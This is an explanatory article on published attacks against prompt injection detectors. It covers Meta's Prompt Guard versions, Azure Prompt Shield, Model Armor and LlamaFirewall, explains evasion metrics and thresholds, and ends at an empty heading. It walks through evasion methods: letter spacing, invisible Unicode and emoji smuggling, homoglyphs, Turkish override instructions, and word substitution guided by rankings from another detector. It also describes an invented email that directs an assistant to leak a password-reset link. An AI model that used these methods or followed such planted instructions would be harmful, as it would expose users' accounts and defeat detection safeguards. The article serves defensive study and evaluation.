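# Published adaptive attacks on commercial and open prompt injection detectors

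## What prompt injection detectors do and how attacks on them are measured

A prompt injection detector is a classifier or language model that screens text before another language model reads it. Developers place detectors in front of chatbots, email assistants and agents (language models that can call tools, for instance to search files or send messages). A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text, so it can treat text planted in that material as an instruction. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in content the model will read, such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its makers trained it to refuse. Many detectors and tests cover both jailbreaks and injections. The protected model is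 the language model or agent that acts on the text the detector lets through.

Since 2024, researchers have published a series of attacks on these detectors, some with success rates near 100%. These rates are easy to misread because researchers use "attack success rate" for different quantities and make very different assumptions about what the attacker can see and how many attempts the attacker gets.

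### One email, from inbox to agent

In a September 2024 post announcing that its Prompt Shields detector was generally available, Microsoft illustrated prompt injection with an invented email assistant that can read messages but cannot write them. Bob uses it to summarise long threads. Eve, the attacker, sends him an ordinary-looking email. In a few lines near the bottom, she instructs the assistant to find a password-reset message in Bob's mailbox, pass the reset link to a web server she controls, and not mention it. When Bob asks for a summary, the application fetches the email and pastes it into a prompt next to the developer's instruction to summarise. The model therefore receives both sets of instructions in the same prompt, with nothing to mark which ones came from Eve.

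With a detector in place, the application first sends the email's text to the detector and waits for a verdict. According to Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026, the developer can choose whether to check the user's input, tool responses (such as the text returned when an agent searches a mailbox), or both. The developer also chooses what happens when the detector flags an attack. Under "block", the flagged email never reaches the protected model and Bob gets no summary. Under "annotate", the system records that it detected an attack and filtered nothing, and the email still goes to the model.

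Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same choice for Google's detector, calling the two modes "inspect only" and "inspect and block". Even in "inspect and block" mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the calling service has to stop the text. If the developer leaves the system in "inspect only" mode, which logs detections without blocking, an attack can succeed even when the detector catches it. Google recommends starting new deployments in this mode.

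If the detector labels Eve's email benign, the email enters the prompt unchanged. The protected model may then follow Eve's instructions or treat them as text to summarise. It may also try to follow them and fail because the developer gave it no tool that can fetch a web address. The attack harms Bob only if the email passes the detector, the model follows Eve's instructions and the tools allow the action.

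### Two common designs

Most open detectors are small fine-tuned classifiers. Their makers take an existing text encoder, usually from Microsoft's DeBERTa family, and train it further on a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts. These encoders have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) gives 184 million parameters for the encoder behind both detectors from the security company Protect AI. Meta's model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* lists 86 million for the larger version of its current detector, counting only the backbone of the network, and 22 million for the smaller one. On a data-centre GPU, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per check for the larger version and 19.3 for the smaller, fast enough for an application to check every message.

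Such a classifier first uses a tokenizer to split the text into tokens, pieces of about four characters on average that come from a fixed vocabulary. A network then converts the tokens into a confidence score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the text is to be an attack. The application flags the text if the score is above a threshold. On Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a two-word greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt demand to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000.

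A detector and the model it protects usually have different tokenizers. Odd spacing or unusual characters can split a word that signals an attack into fragments absent from the detector's training data, while the much larger protected model still recognizes the word. Meta modified the tokenizer of Prompt Guard 2 to resist this.

Detectors are also constrained by text length. Prompt Guard 2 handles 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Overflow* that a common rule is to give the whole text the highest score of any segment. The detector then judges each segment without seeing the others.

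The other common design is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted or fine-tuned to decide whether a text is an attack. The application sends the judge a prompt containing the email and a request for a verdict, then reads the answer. A judge costs more per check than a small classifier, but a developer can tell it in plain words what the application is for, which helps it assess instructions that are normal in one product and suspicious in another. But a judge also follows instructions, so an attacker can write some of the text as instructions to the judge.

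Some detectors check whether a text changes a language model's behavior, rather than asking the model to classify the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, Data Sentinel, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Data Sentinel tells a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. It treats the text as safe if the model returns the key and flags it otherwise, since the text has evidently diverted the model.

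### The detectors and what they look for

Between them, Hackett and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues attacked the nine classifiers and screening services in this table.

| Detector | Maker | Released | Design | Weights | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v1 | Protect AI | 25 November 2023 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base | Open | Injections; researchers also tested it on jailbreaks |
| Prompt Shields ("Azure Prompt Shield" in most studies) | Microsoft | Preview March 2024; generally available by September 2024 | Classifier, details undisclosed | Closed | Both, with separate scans for user prompts and documents |
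| Protect AI v2 | Protect AI | 21 April 2024 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base | Open | Injections in English |
| Prompt Guard | Meta | July 2024 | Fine-tuned mDeBERTa-v3-base (multilingual) | Open | Both, under separate labels |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | Nvidia | 2024 | Random forest (many decision trees that vote) over numerical summaries of the text | Open | Jailbreaks |
| Model Armor | Google Cloud | 3 February 2025 | Undisclosed | Closed | Both |
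| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M and 22M) | Meta | April 2025 | Fine-tuned mDeBERTa and DeBERTa-xsmall | Open | Both, under one label |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | Vijil | 2025 | Fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer encoder | Open | Injections; researchers also tested it on jailbreaks |
| PIGuard | Academic researchers | 2025 | Fine-tuned BERT-type classifier | Open | Injections |

A detector can change while its product name stays the same. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google upgraded the injection filter in March 2025, again in June 2025 for one American region, and in September 2025 for its European endpoint. Customers could not choose between versions until May 2026, when Google introduced version 3. Version 4 followed on 18 September 2026, and versions 1 and 2 retire on 17 December in most regions. The filter's input limit also rose from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 65,536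 in August 2026. A 2025 test result for Model Armor therefore applies to a filter that Google has since replaced, and two researchers who tested it in the same month from different regions may have tested different models.

The makers also disagree about what counts as an attack. Microsoft's 2024 post points out that a request to find important emails and forward them to some address is innocuous when the user types it but dangerous when it appears in an incoming message. Meta's first Prompt Guard handled this with two labels. "Jailbreak" marked explicit attempts to override the rules, and "injection" marked any instruction-like content that didn't belong in third-party material. Microsoft's catalogue page for *Prompt Guard 86M* advises developers to filter user input on the jailbreak label only and third-party content on both.

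Meta dropped the injection label in Prompt Guard 2 because it had found that objective "too broad to be useful". The newer model marks a text as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. A polite planted request that overrides nothing falls outside that definition, so if Prompt Guard 2 lets it through, the classifier has worked as Meta designed it, even if the attack succeeds.

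### Evasion rate and end-to-end success rate

The evasion rate is the share of malicious texts that the detector labels benign, regardless of what the protected model then does. The end-to-end success rate is the share of attempts in which the text passes the detector and the protected model also carries out the attacker's task. Suppose a researcher sends 100 attack texts through a detector to an email agent. The detector labels 80 of them benign, and 30 of those 80 make the agent carry out the attacker's task. The evasion rate is 80% and the end-to-end success rate is 30%.

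Both numbers are correct, and either could be reported as the headline result. The gap between them has two main causes. First, the protected model has some resistance of its own, since its makers usually train it to ignore planted instructions. Second, the changes that get a text past a detector can also make it fail as an instruction. If half the letters in a sentence are swapped, the detector may classify it as harmless because it is unrecognizable, and the agent may be unable to interpret it for the same reason.

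Neither rate shows how much protection the detector added. To measure that, the researcher has to run the same 100 texts with the detector switched off. If 30 texts control the agent with the detector on and 35 do with it off, the detector prevented only five successes. If 90 do with it off, the detector prevented 60.

Published studies differ on which rate they report. The best-known study of Azure Prompt Shield, by Hackett and colleagues, measured only evasion. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past the detector and the model behind it then reconstructs and executes the malicious instruction. Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors with a working model behind them and required success against both. All three groups use the term "attack success", but their percentages are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

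### False positives and thresholds

Judging a detector requires both its evasion rate and its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags as attacks, because a detector that flags every text has an evasion rate of zero but is useless. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails in a day, ten of them attacks, and its detector catches all ten. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the detector also stops about ten harmless emails. If the rate is 10%, it stops about a thousand, and the staff would soon switch it off.

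The higher figure is plausible. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports a test on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. The detector caught 99.74% of the attacks, 91.59% of the texts it flagged were attacks, and its overall accuracy was 95.25%. These figures imply that about half the test prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. In the invented inbox, where only one email in a thousand is an attack, the same rate would stop about 930 harmless emails along with the ten attacks, so about 99% of flags would be false alarms. Emails differ from the prompts Protect AI tested, so the real rate could be better or worse, but the arithmetic shows that a detector can look much more reliable on a balanced test set than it would be where attacks are rare.

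If a developer lowers the threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also stops more harmless text. A common default, described on the Mozilla.ai documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, is to choose the more probable label, which for two labels means a threshold of 0.5. For *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a third-party adaptation of Meta's model, keeping false positives to at most 2% required a threshold of 0.9808. Model Armor offers three settings instead of a numeric threshold. Google warns of a high risk of false positives at the most sensitive setting and suggests that developers start with one of the other two.

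A detector can have a nearly perfect AUC and still miss most attacks when it is allowed few false alarms. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. On a private test of English jailbreaks, Meta reports an AUC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.998 for Prompt Guard 2 (86M). But when Meta set each model's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts, the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second caught 97.5%. A small share of harmless texts with very high scores barely changes the AUC, but it pushes the threshold above the scores of most attacks. These are Meta's own figures, and nobody had revised the attacks to beat the detector.

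When a detector protects an agent, false alarms reduce utility, the share of legitimate user tasks that the system completes with the detector in place. Meta compared detectors in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents do office-type tasks while reading content that may contain injections. At thresholds that reduced utility by 3%, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) prevented 81.2% of attacks and Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%.

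Attackers benefit from the same trade-off. Many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues read like routine office notices and made no open attempt to overrule the user. A detector could catch these only by also flagging many genuine notices. An evasion rate is hard to interpret without the detector's threshold and false positive rate, because the researcher may have beaten a usable detector or one set so leniently that it stopped very little anyway.

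### Attackers, access and attempts

A static attack is a fixed text or template written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed for that defence or revised in response to its output. Most vendors and many academic groups test on collections of static attacks, which often circulated publicly before the detector existed and may resemble its training data. Such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting, a defence that marks off text in the prompt so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

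That search, like most automated adaptive attacks, runs in a loop. A program generates candidate texts, often with a language model, submits them to the system, and scores the results. It then uses the most promising candidates to produce the next batch. Human attackers follow much the same process, but they try fewer candidates and make better guesses.

How well the loop works depends on what the attacker learns from each try. A white-box attacker can use the detector's weights to calculate which change to the text would lower its score fastest. Anyone can do this with the open detectors in the table. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs. If the detector returns a confidence score, the attacker can see that a change lowered it from 0.99 to 0.90 and try more changes like it. If the detector returns only a label, as Prompt Shields does, most changes have no visible effect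 until one works. Eve may not even see a label. When the reset link fails to arrive, she cannot tell whether the detector stopped her email or the assistant ignored it.

Studies define "white-box" differently. Nasr and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with full knowledge of the model, and they divide black-box attackers into those who see scores and those who see only the final output. Hackett and colleagues call a detector white-box if it returns confidence scores.

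The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's access. If each text an attacker sends has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k, which is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. An adaptive attacker should do better than this, since later texts build on earlier ones. Resending the same text to a classifier does worse, because the classifier will normally return the same score each time.

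Counting successes by scenario instead of by attempt can change a result just as drastically. If an attack is tried 50 times in each of 20 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each, its success rate is 2% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

Published attacks allow the attacker anywhere from a handful of queries to an unlimited number. Zhou and colleagues give their attacker a limited number of trial queries that return only "allow" or "block". Hackett and colleagues assume access without rate limits. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume large computing resources because they want to learn whether a defence can be broken, regardless of the effort required. They note that GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix.

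Eve can do nearly all her testing before she sends Bob a single message, either on a downloaded copy of an open detector or through her own account with a closed one. She therefore doesn't need to send him 256,000 emails, which would be noticed. A study that states its query budget should report the queries used in preparation separately from the texts sent to the target, because a limit on traffic to Bob's mailbox restricts only the latter.

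## Letter spacing against Meta's Prompt Guard, and the tests of its successor

Meta publishes the weights of its detectors, so an attacker can study them offline. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, did this in July 2024 with Prompt-Guard-86M, the first version of Meta's detector. Meta had just released it with its Llama 3.1 language models. Priyanshu found that the detector almost always classified a malicious prompt as benign if the prompt had a space between every letter and no punctuation. Robust Intelligence published the finding in *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) on 29 July.

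### How a comparison with the base model exposed the weakness

Meta had made the detector by fine-tuning Microsoft's mDeBERTa-v3-base. Both sets of weights were public, so Priyanshu could check what Meta's training had changed. The comparison covered the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, and training adjusts these numbers. For every token that the two models shared, Priyanshu calculated the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the change:

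MAE(t) = (1/d) × Σ |fᵢ(t) − bᵢ(t)|

Here bᵢ(t) is the i-th number in the token's embedding in the base model, fᵢ(t) is the corresponding number after fine-tuning, and d is the length of the embedding. An MAE near zero means fine-tuning barely changed the token's embedding.

The average change over all shared tokens was below 0.0003, so the ranking of the tokens was more informative than the size of the changes. "Poem", "passage" and "news" were among the words that changed most. Robust Intelligence links "poem" to a known attack that tells a chatbot to repeat the word forever, which can make it output pieces of its training data. Single English letters, special characters, emojis and Unicode symbols hardly changed.

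A token's embedding changes mainly when the token appears in the training examples, so the result suggested that Meta had trained the detector on few attacks spelled out letter by letter. It didn't prove that the detector would miss such attacks, because embeddings are only the network's first layer and fine-tuning also adjusts the later ones. But it gave Priyanshu a reason to try putting spaces between the letters of a word, which makes the tokenizer produce a run of single letters.

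Priyanshu needed white-box access to find the weakness, but an attacker can use the method without it. The same change works on any prompt, and a short script can apply it without querying the detector, whereas many attacks on classifiers require a separate search for each text.

### Detection before and after

Priyanshu tested the method on 450 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether language models refuse. Prompt-Guard-86M flagged all 450 in their original form but only one after Priyanshu spaced out the letters and removed the punctuation, an evasion rate of 99.8%.

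The initial perfect score is weak evidence that the detector can recognize injections. SORRY-Bench prompts ask for harmful content, and most do not try to override anyone's instructions. The trade publication SC Media reports in *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* that the detector labeled 433 of the 450 prompts as injections and 17 as jailbreaks. Its example of a prompt labeled as an injection is a plain question about making a bomb. The injection label was so broad that the detector may have flagged many of these prompts simply because they were requests. Robust Intelligence did not report how many harmless requests the detector would have flagged.

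The attack's practical effect also depends on which labels a developer filters on. The guidance in Microsoft's catalogue is to filter users' own messages on the jailbreak label alone. If SC Media's breakdown gives the labels that the detector assigned, a developer who followed that guidance would have stopped only 17 of the 450 prompts, even without the added spaces. For third-party content, where both labels count, the attack reduced detection from 450 prompts to one.

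### Whether the protected model obeyed

Neither account of the finding gives an end-to-end success rate. Robust Intelligence states that language models understand spaced-out text and provides examples. SC Media reports that the researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude a spaced-out request to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Both models understood the request but refused it.

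A fuller test would send the same attacks, spaced and unspaced, to a model with no detector and compare how often it carried them out. If the rates were similar, that would show that spacing barely weakens the attacks. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, classifies the finding as a hazard because it opened a clear route to harm but nobody had reported any.

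The missing test matters for Meta's case for using the detector. In the original model card, which Microsoft reproduces, Meta argued that an attack has to get past both Prompt Guard and the language model behind it. Meta added that the elaborate prompts that defeat a language model's safety training tend to be easier to detect. Letter spacing undermines this second argument, because an attacker can write an elaborate prompt and then space it out. The language model can still stop the attack if it resists the spaced text, as ChatGPT and Claude did in the one example that SC Media describes.

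Meta also argued that less motivated attackers fall back on common injection phrases, which are easy to detect. That was probably true of people who copied well-known prompts unchanged, but after July 2024 they could also copy a simple method for disguising those prompts.

### Meta's response, from a fix to a new model

Priyanshu reported the weakness to Meta, suggested countermeasures and opened a public issue on GitHub. By 29 July, Meta had acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. Cisco later bought Robust Intelligence and republished the write-up. Cisco's version, *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier*, now says that Meta "acknowledged the issue and fixed it", but not whether Meta changed the model's weights or the code that prepares text for it. Either way, a developer running an earlier copy would have had to update it to benefit.

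On 11 March 2025 the security company Mindgard told Meta that an attacker could fully evade Prompt Guard or greatly reduce its accuracy. Two days later Mindgard published a notice, *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025). In a study published the following month, Hackett and colleagues tested many kinds of character changes on Prompt Guard and five other systems.

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 at the end of April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of agent safeguards that the company also uses in its own products. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes two other main components. AlignmentCheck, which Meta calls experimental, uses a large language model to check whether the agent's latest action still serves the user's request, given that request and a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. CodeShield checks code written by a language model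 for insecure patterns.

### What changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta's first change was to drop the injection label, leaving only benign and malicious. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the wider objective had caused too many false positives, because a classifier given only a piece of text has no information about the user's request or the application's purpose. They recommend AlignmentCheck for subtler attacks. Meta's documentation nevertheless calls Prompt Guard 2 a "drop-in replacement" for the first version in all use cases. A developer who relied on the injection label to screen web pages or emails would lose that check by switching, unless they added another.

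The second change was to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The classifier produces two raw numbers for each text, b for benign and m for malicious. The confidence score is eᵐ / (eᵇ + eᵐ). Standard training uses cross-entropy loss, which falls as the score approaches the correct answer. It goes on falling, by ever smaller amounts, even after the classifier has the answer right, so training can push b and m far apart on familiar examples. Meta added a penalty based on energy, a quantity from earlier research on recognizing inputs unlike the training data:

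E = −log(eᵇ + eᵐ)

If a harmless prompt produces b = 2 and m = −2, its score is about 0.018 and its energy is about −2. If it produces b = 10 and m = −10, the score is almost exactly zero and the energy is about −10. Both outputs correctly classify the prompt as harmless, but Meta penalizes large negative energies on harmless prompts, so training discourages the second. The penalty is meant to keep the classifier from fitting the harmless training examples too closely and then misjudging unfamiliar prompts. Meta credits the new loss with the second version's gain in detection at a false positive rate of 1%. The penalty has little to do with letter spacing, since it applies to harmless prompts and Meta introduced it to reduce false alarms.

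Meta also enlarged the training data with newly generated attacks and examples from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attacked earlier Prompt Guard versions. The second version could therefore have been trained on attacks that beat the first, though Meta doesn't say whether these included spaced-out prompts.

The modified tokenizer is the change that directly addresses Priyanshu's finding. Meta says it resists inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens, and Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it similarly. Neither document explains how it works or reports a detection rate for spaced-out prompts. The obvious test would have been to run the same 450 prompts through the new model, with and without spacing.

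A researcher at the security company SpecterOps tried a range of prompts on the 86M version soon after its release. In *Tokenization Confusion* (June 2025), the researcher traced a remaining weakness to Unigram tokenization, which divides a text into the most probable sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can alter a text so that a different division becomes the most probable, and the classifier may then mislabel a malicious prompt. Meta's repair may well stop plain letter spacing, but it did not prevent all attacks through the tokenizer.

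### Meta's robustness figures

The table shows results from AgentDojo alongside Meta's results on its private collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which Meta kept separate from the training data.

| Model | English jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | AUC on the multilingual set | AgentDojo attacks prevented at a 3% loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 21.2% | 0.983 | 67.6% |
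| Prompt Guard 2 86M (2025) | 97.5% | 0.995 | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M (2025) | 88.7% | 0.942 | 78.4% |

The improvement is far smaller on AgentDojo than on the jailbreak set. The 22M version also does worse than the 2024 model on the multilingual set, which Meta attributes to the lack of a small base encoder pretrained on many languages.

For the AgentDojo test, Chennabasappa and colleagues scanned recorded conversations step by step instead of running live agents. The recordings came from ten language models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Every attack in them used one template, which presents the planted text as important instructions. The researchers counted an attack as prevented if it had succeeded in the recording and the scanner flagged the conversation at any point. This is a test against static attacks, because the attacker in a recording cannot rewrite a flagged message.

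In a separate comparison of the components, the attacks succeeded in 17.6% of the recordings without a safeguard, and the agents completed 47.7% of the legitimate tasks (their utility). Prompt Guard 2 86M alone reduced attack success to 7.5%, with utility almost unchanged at 47.0%. This is a 57% reduction in attack success. The 81.2% reduction in the table comes from a threshold set to give up more utility, 3%. AlignmentCheck, using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, cut attack success to 2.9% but also cut utility to 43.1%. The two together cut attack success to 1.75% and utility to 42.7%, so the agents completed about a tenth fewer legitimate tasks than they did without a safeguard.

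Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDojo covers a narrow class of attacks and that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against a wider range. They also warn that an attacker could write an injection aimed at AlignmentCheck. To reduce that risk, they withhold raw tool output from AlignmentCheck and recommend scanning its input with Prompt Guard first. The scan helps only if Prompt Guard recognizes the injection. Meta's model card lists attacks designed to bypass detection as a known limitation, and Nasr and colleagues later used an automated search to test Prompt Guard 2 against such attacks.

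### Trendyol's test of LlamaFirewall

The application security team at Trendyol, a large Turkish e-commerce company, tested LlamaFirewall while considering language models for its internal developer tools. It sent its first findings to Meta on 5 May 2025, six days after the date on the LlamaFirewall paper. Cyber Security News' *Meta’s Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that half of the team's 100 attack texts got past the firewall. Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), a student's summary of the work, gives the same result.

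Trendyol used three methods against Prompt Guard 2. In one, the team used a Turkish instruction to ignore earlier directions. In another, it replaced some letters with similar-looking digits, and the 86M model gave these texts negligible scores. In the third, it used invisible Unicode characters to hide an instruction inside a harmless question about the capital of France, and LlamaFirewall gave the text a threat score of zero. The team also found that CodeShield had approved code with a textbook database vulnerability, but that failure concerned checking a model's output rather than detecting injections.

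Prompt Guard 2 is a neural classifier with no keyword list, so gaps in its training are a likelier explanation for the bypasses than Cyber Security News's conclusion that the firewall depends largely on English keywords and exact matches. Meta says it trained the 86M version on attacks in English and other languages, but Turkish is not among the eight languages in which it reports evaluating the model. The failure on invisible characters is harder for Meta to excuse, because Chennabasappa and colleagues list invisible text in a document, including zero-width text, among the attacks that Prompt Guard should detect. A year earlier, Priyanshu had pointed out that fine-tuning barely changed the first version's embeddings for Unicode symbols.

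The overall rate of 50% is hard to interpret because neither account gives the number of texts for each method, the threshold, or the share of harmless texts that the same settings would have flagged. The same detector could have scored very differently on a set with more Turkish or more plain English texts. The rate also can't be compared with Meta's 97.5%, which was measured on different attacks at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Trendyol's examples are stronger evidence than its percentage, since each identifies a kind of text that the detector missed.

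Cyber Security News reports that a language model carried out the hidden instruction in the question about France. Claremont Graduate University describes this instruction as merely telling the model to answer with a greeting. Neither account identifies the model, gives a success rate, or establishes that the model was running behind LlamaFirewall at the time. They also don't mention a test of AlignmentCheck, the component Meta recommends for attacks that Prompt Guard misses.

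Meta acknowledged Trendyol's report and began an internal review. On 3 June 2025 it closed the report as "informative" and paid no bounty. Companies generally use this category for reports that are useful but do not describe a vulnerability they intend to fix. The decision is consistent with the model card, where Meta had already listed deliberate evasion as a limitation. In the card, Meta also invites users to report weaknesses and promises to consider improvements for future versions. In 2024, by contrast, Meta responded to the letter-spacing report by working on a fix. Trendyol separately reported the invisible-character problem to Google, which closed that report as a duplicate.

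### Both versions remain in use

As of August 2026, Meta still described Prompt Guard 2 as the new model in its documentation and told developers to migrate to it, but many may not have done so. The first version was still available on Hugging Face in September 2026, with about 4.5 million downloads over an unstated period. The page for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 shows 147,935 downloads in a month. The two counts may cover different periods, so they may not be comparable. They also do not show how many applications rely on either version, because automated systems can download the same model many times.

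## Character changes and word substitutions against Azure Prompt Shield and five open detectors

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors against twelve character techniques, including letter spacing, and eight methods that alter the words a detector relies on most. The researchers were from Lancaster University and Mindgard, a security company that began there. They first circulated the study in April 2025 as *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* and published it at a workshop in Vienna that August.

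Mindgard sells automated attack testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that detectors fail. But outsiders can check much of the work. According to Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, it released every original prompt with its altered versions, labelled by technique.

### The detectors and the test prompts

The six detectors were Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, both versions of Protect AI's classifier, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect and Vijil Prompt Injection. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 a few weeks after the study first appeared, so the results don't cover it. The Azure results apply to the service as it ran before April 2025.

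The researchers used 476 injections from the safe-guard-prompt-injection dataset and 78 jailbreaks from an open-source collection. With only 78 jailbreaks, each one accounts for 1.3 percentage points of a jailbreak result. Protect AI had not trained the second version of its detector on jailbreaks, and the researchers took this into account when testing it.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the detector's verdict on the original, then altered the text and submitted it again. They counted the attack as successful if the detector labelled the altered text benign. They placed the detectors in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the percentages are evasion rates based only on the detectors' verdicts.

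### Character injection

Each character technique rewrites a whole prompt by a fixed rule. Some replace letters with accented versions, digits or near-identical characters from other alphabets. Others insert spaces or invisible zero-width characters between letters, turn the text upside down or change its display direction. An attacker needs only a short script to apply them, as with Priyanshu's letter spacing.

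People can still understand most of the altered prompts, and large language models often can too, but a small classifier may receive token sequences that were rare or absent in its training data. Mindgard's *Bypassing LLM guardrails*, a later summary of the study, attributes the missed detections to classifiers' dependence on familiar character patterns and recommends adding altered prompts to their training data.

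More training would not help against two of the techniques, emoji smuggling and Unicode tags, which hide text in characters that a screen does not display. Emoji smuggling uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally specify how the symbol before them should look. Mindgard found that the detectors' tokenizers discarded the hidden text before classification, so the network classified only what remained, which might be a harmless emoji. Emoji smuggling evaded several detectors every time, including Azure Prompt Shield and Protect AI v2.

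A 100% evasion rate of this kind is weak evidence of how well a classifier recognizes attacks, because the tokenizer deleted the hidden characters before the classifier received the text. A developer could decode the characters and send their contents to the detector, or delete them from both the detector's and the protected model's copies of the text. Deleting them only from the detector's copy would achieve nothing, since the tokenizer already does that.

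The two versions of Protect AI's detector illustrate the limits of retraining. Both use the same encoder, and further training normally leaves an encoder's tokenizer unchanged. New training examples can change how the classifier weighs the words it receives, but they can't restore text that the tokenizer has removed. The two versions are comparable only on the injection prompts, because only v1 was also tested on the jailbreaks.

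Both classifiers are used more widely than their own download counts suggest, because developers often run them inside larger packages. Mindgard reports that basic techniques also bypassed LLM Guard, an open-source screening package downloaded more than 225,000 times in March 2025.

### How the word-substitution methods work

The eight word-substitution methods come from older research on fooling text classifiers, and the researchers ran them with an existing software library called TextAttack. Unlike the character techniques, they adapt to the detector. They work in two steps:

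1. The program ranks the words in the prompt by how much each one influences the detector's verdict.
2. It alters the words in that order, submitting each new version to the detector until the verdict changes to benign or it runs out of changes to try.

A common way to measure influence is to remove a word and see how far the confidence score falls:

I(w) = s(x) − s(x without w)

Here x is the full prompt, w is one of its words, and s is the detector's confidence score. Suppose a prompt scores 0.98. Removing "disregard" lowers the score to 0.70, so that word's influence is 0.28. Removing "the" leaves the score at 0.98, so its influence is zero. The program should therefore change "disregard" first. With access to the detector's weights, it can also estimate influence from gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in the input.

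The methods differ mainly in the second step. Bert-Attack and BAE use a language model to propose words that fit the context. TextFooler, PWWS and Alzantot's method swap in words of similar meaning. DeepWordBug and Pruthi's method introduce small spelling changes, and TextBugger mixes several kinds of edit, so "word substitution" is a slightly loose name for the group. All eight try to make few changes so that a reader can still understand the prompt.

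The ranking step works poorly against Azure Prompt Shield, which returns only a label. Removing one word from an obvious attack rarely changes the label, so nearly every word appears to have no influence.

### Borrowed word rankings against Azure

Hackett and colleagues got around this by ranking the words with Protect AI v2, a detector that does return scores and whose weights anyone can download. They then used that ranking to choose which words to alter in the attack on Azure. This raised the success rate of most methods. One rose from 65.34% to 73.11%, or from 311 to 348 of the 476 injections.

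Only the ranking carries over from one detector to the other, so the attacker still has to send the altered prompts to Azure and read its verdicts. The method works to the extent that both detectors react to the same words, which is plausible for classifiers trained to recognize the same kinds of attack. Hiding a detector's weights and scores therefore protects it less when another company publishes a similar detector.

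The benefit to the attacker was modest in this example. The method succeeded about 65% of the time without the ranking borrowed from Protect AI v2, which added 37 successful prompts. A detector closer to Azure's in design or training might have provided a more effective ranking. The result is mainly evidence that an attacker can do part of the preparation offline, where the vendor can't observe it or limit the number of queries.

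### Prompt Guard's opposite results

Character changes evaded Meta's Prompt Guard far more often than word substitutions did. On the injection prompts, the average evasion rate was 70.44% across the character techniques and 2.76% across the word-substitution methods. Word substitutions succeeded in about 105 of 3,808 attempts, even though the search for substitutions could use the detector's scores.

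The contrast fits Robust Intelligence's earlier finding that Meta's training had hardly changed the embeddings of single letters and special characters. Word substitutions, however, normally leave the prompt fluent and made of familiar tokens.

The broad injection label may also have helped Prompt Guard resist word substitutions, because a planted instruction is still an instruction after the attacker swaps a few words for synonyms. If so, the same breadth that helped Prompt Guard also caused the false positives that later led Meta to drop the label.

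The results for the two kinds of attack are so far apart that averaging them would be misleading. A developer could make a detector less vulnerable to character changes by normalizing the text, which means converting accented letters and lookalikes to a standard form before classification. Normalization would not help against attacks that replace ordinary words with other ordinary words. Mindgard concludes that no detector was consistently better than the rest.

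### Correcting for attacks that the detectors missed anyway

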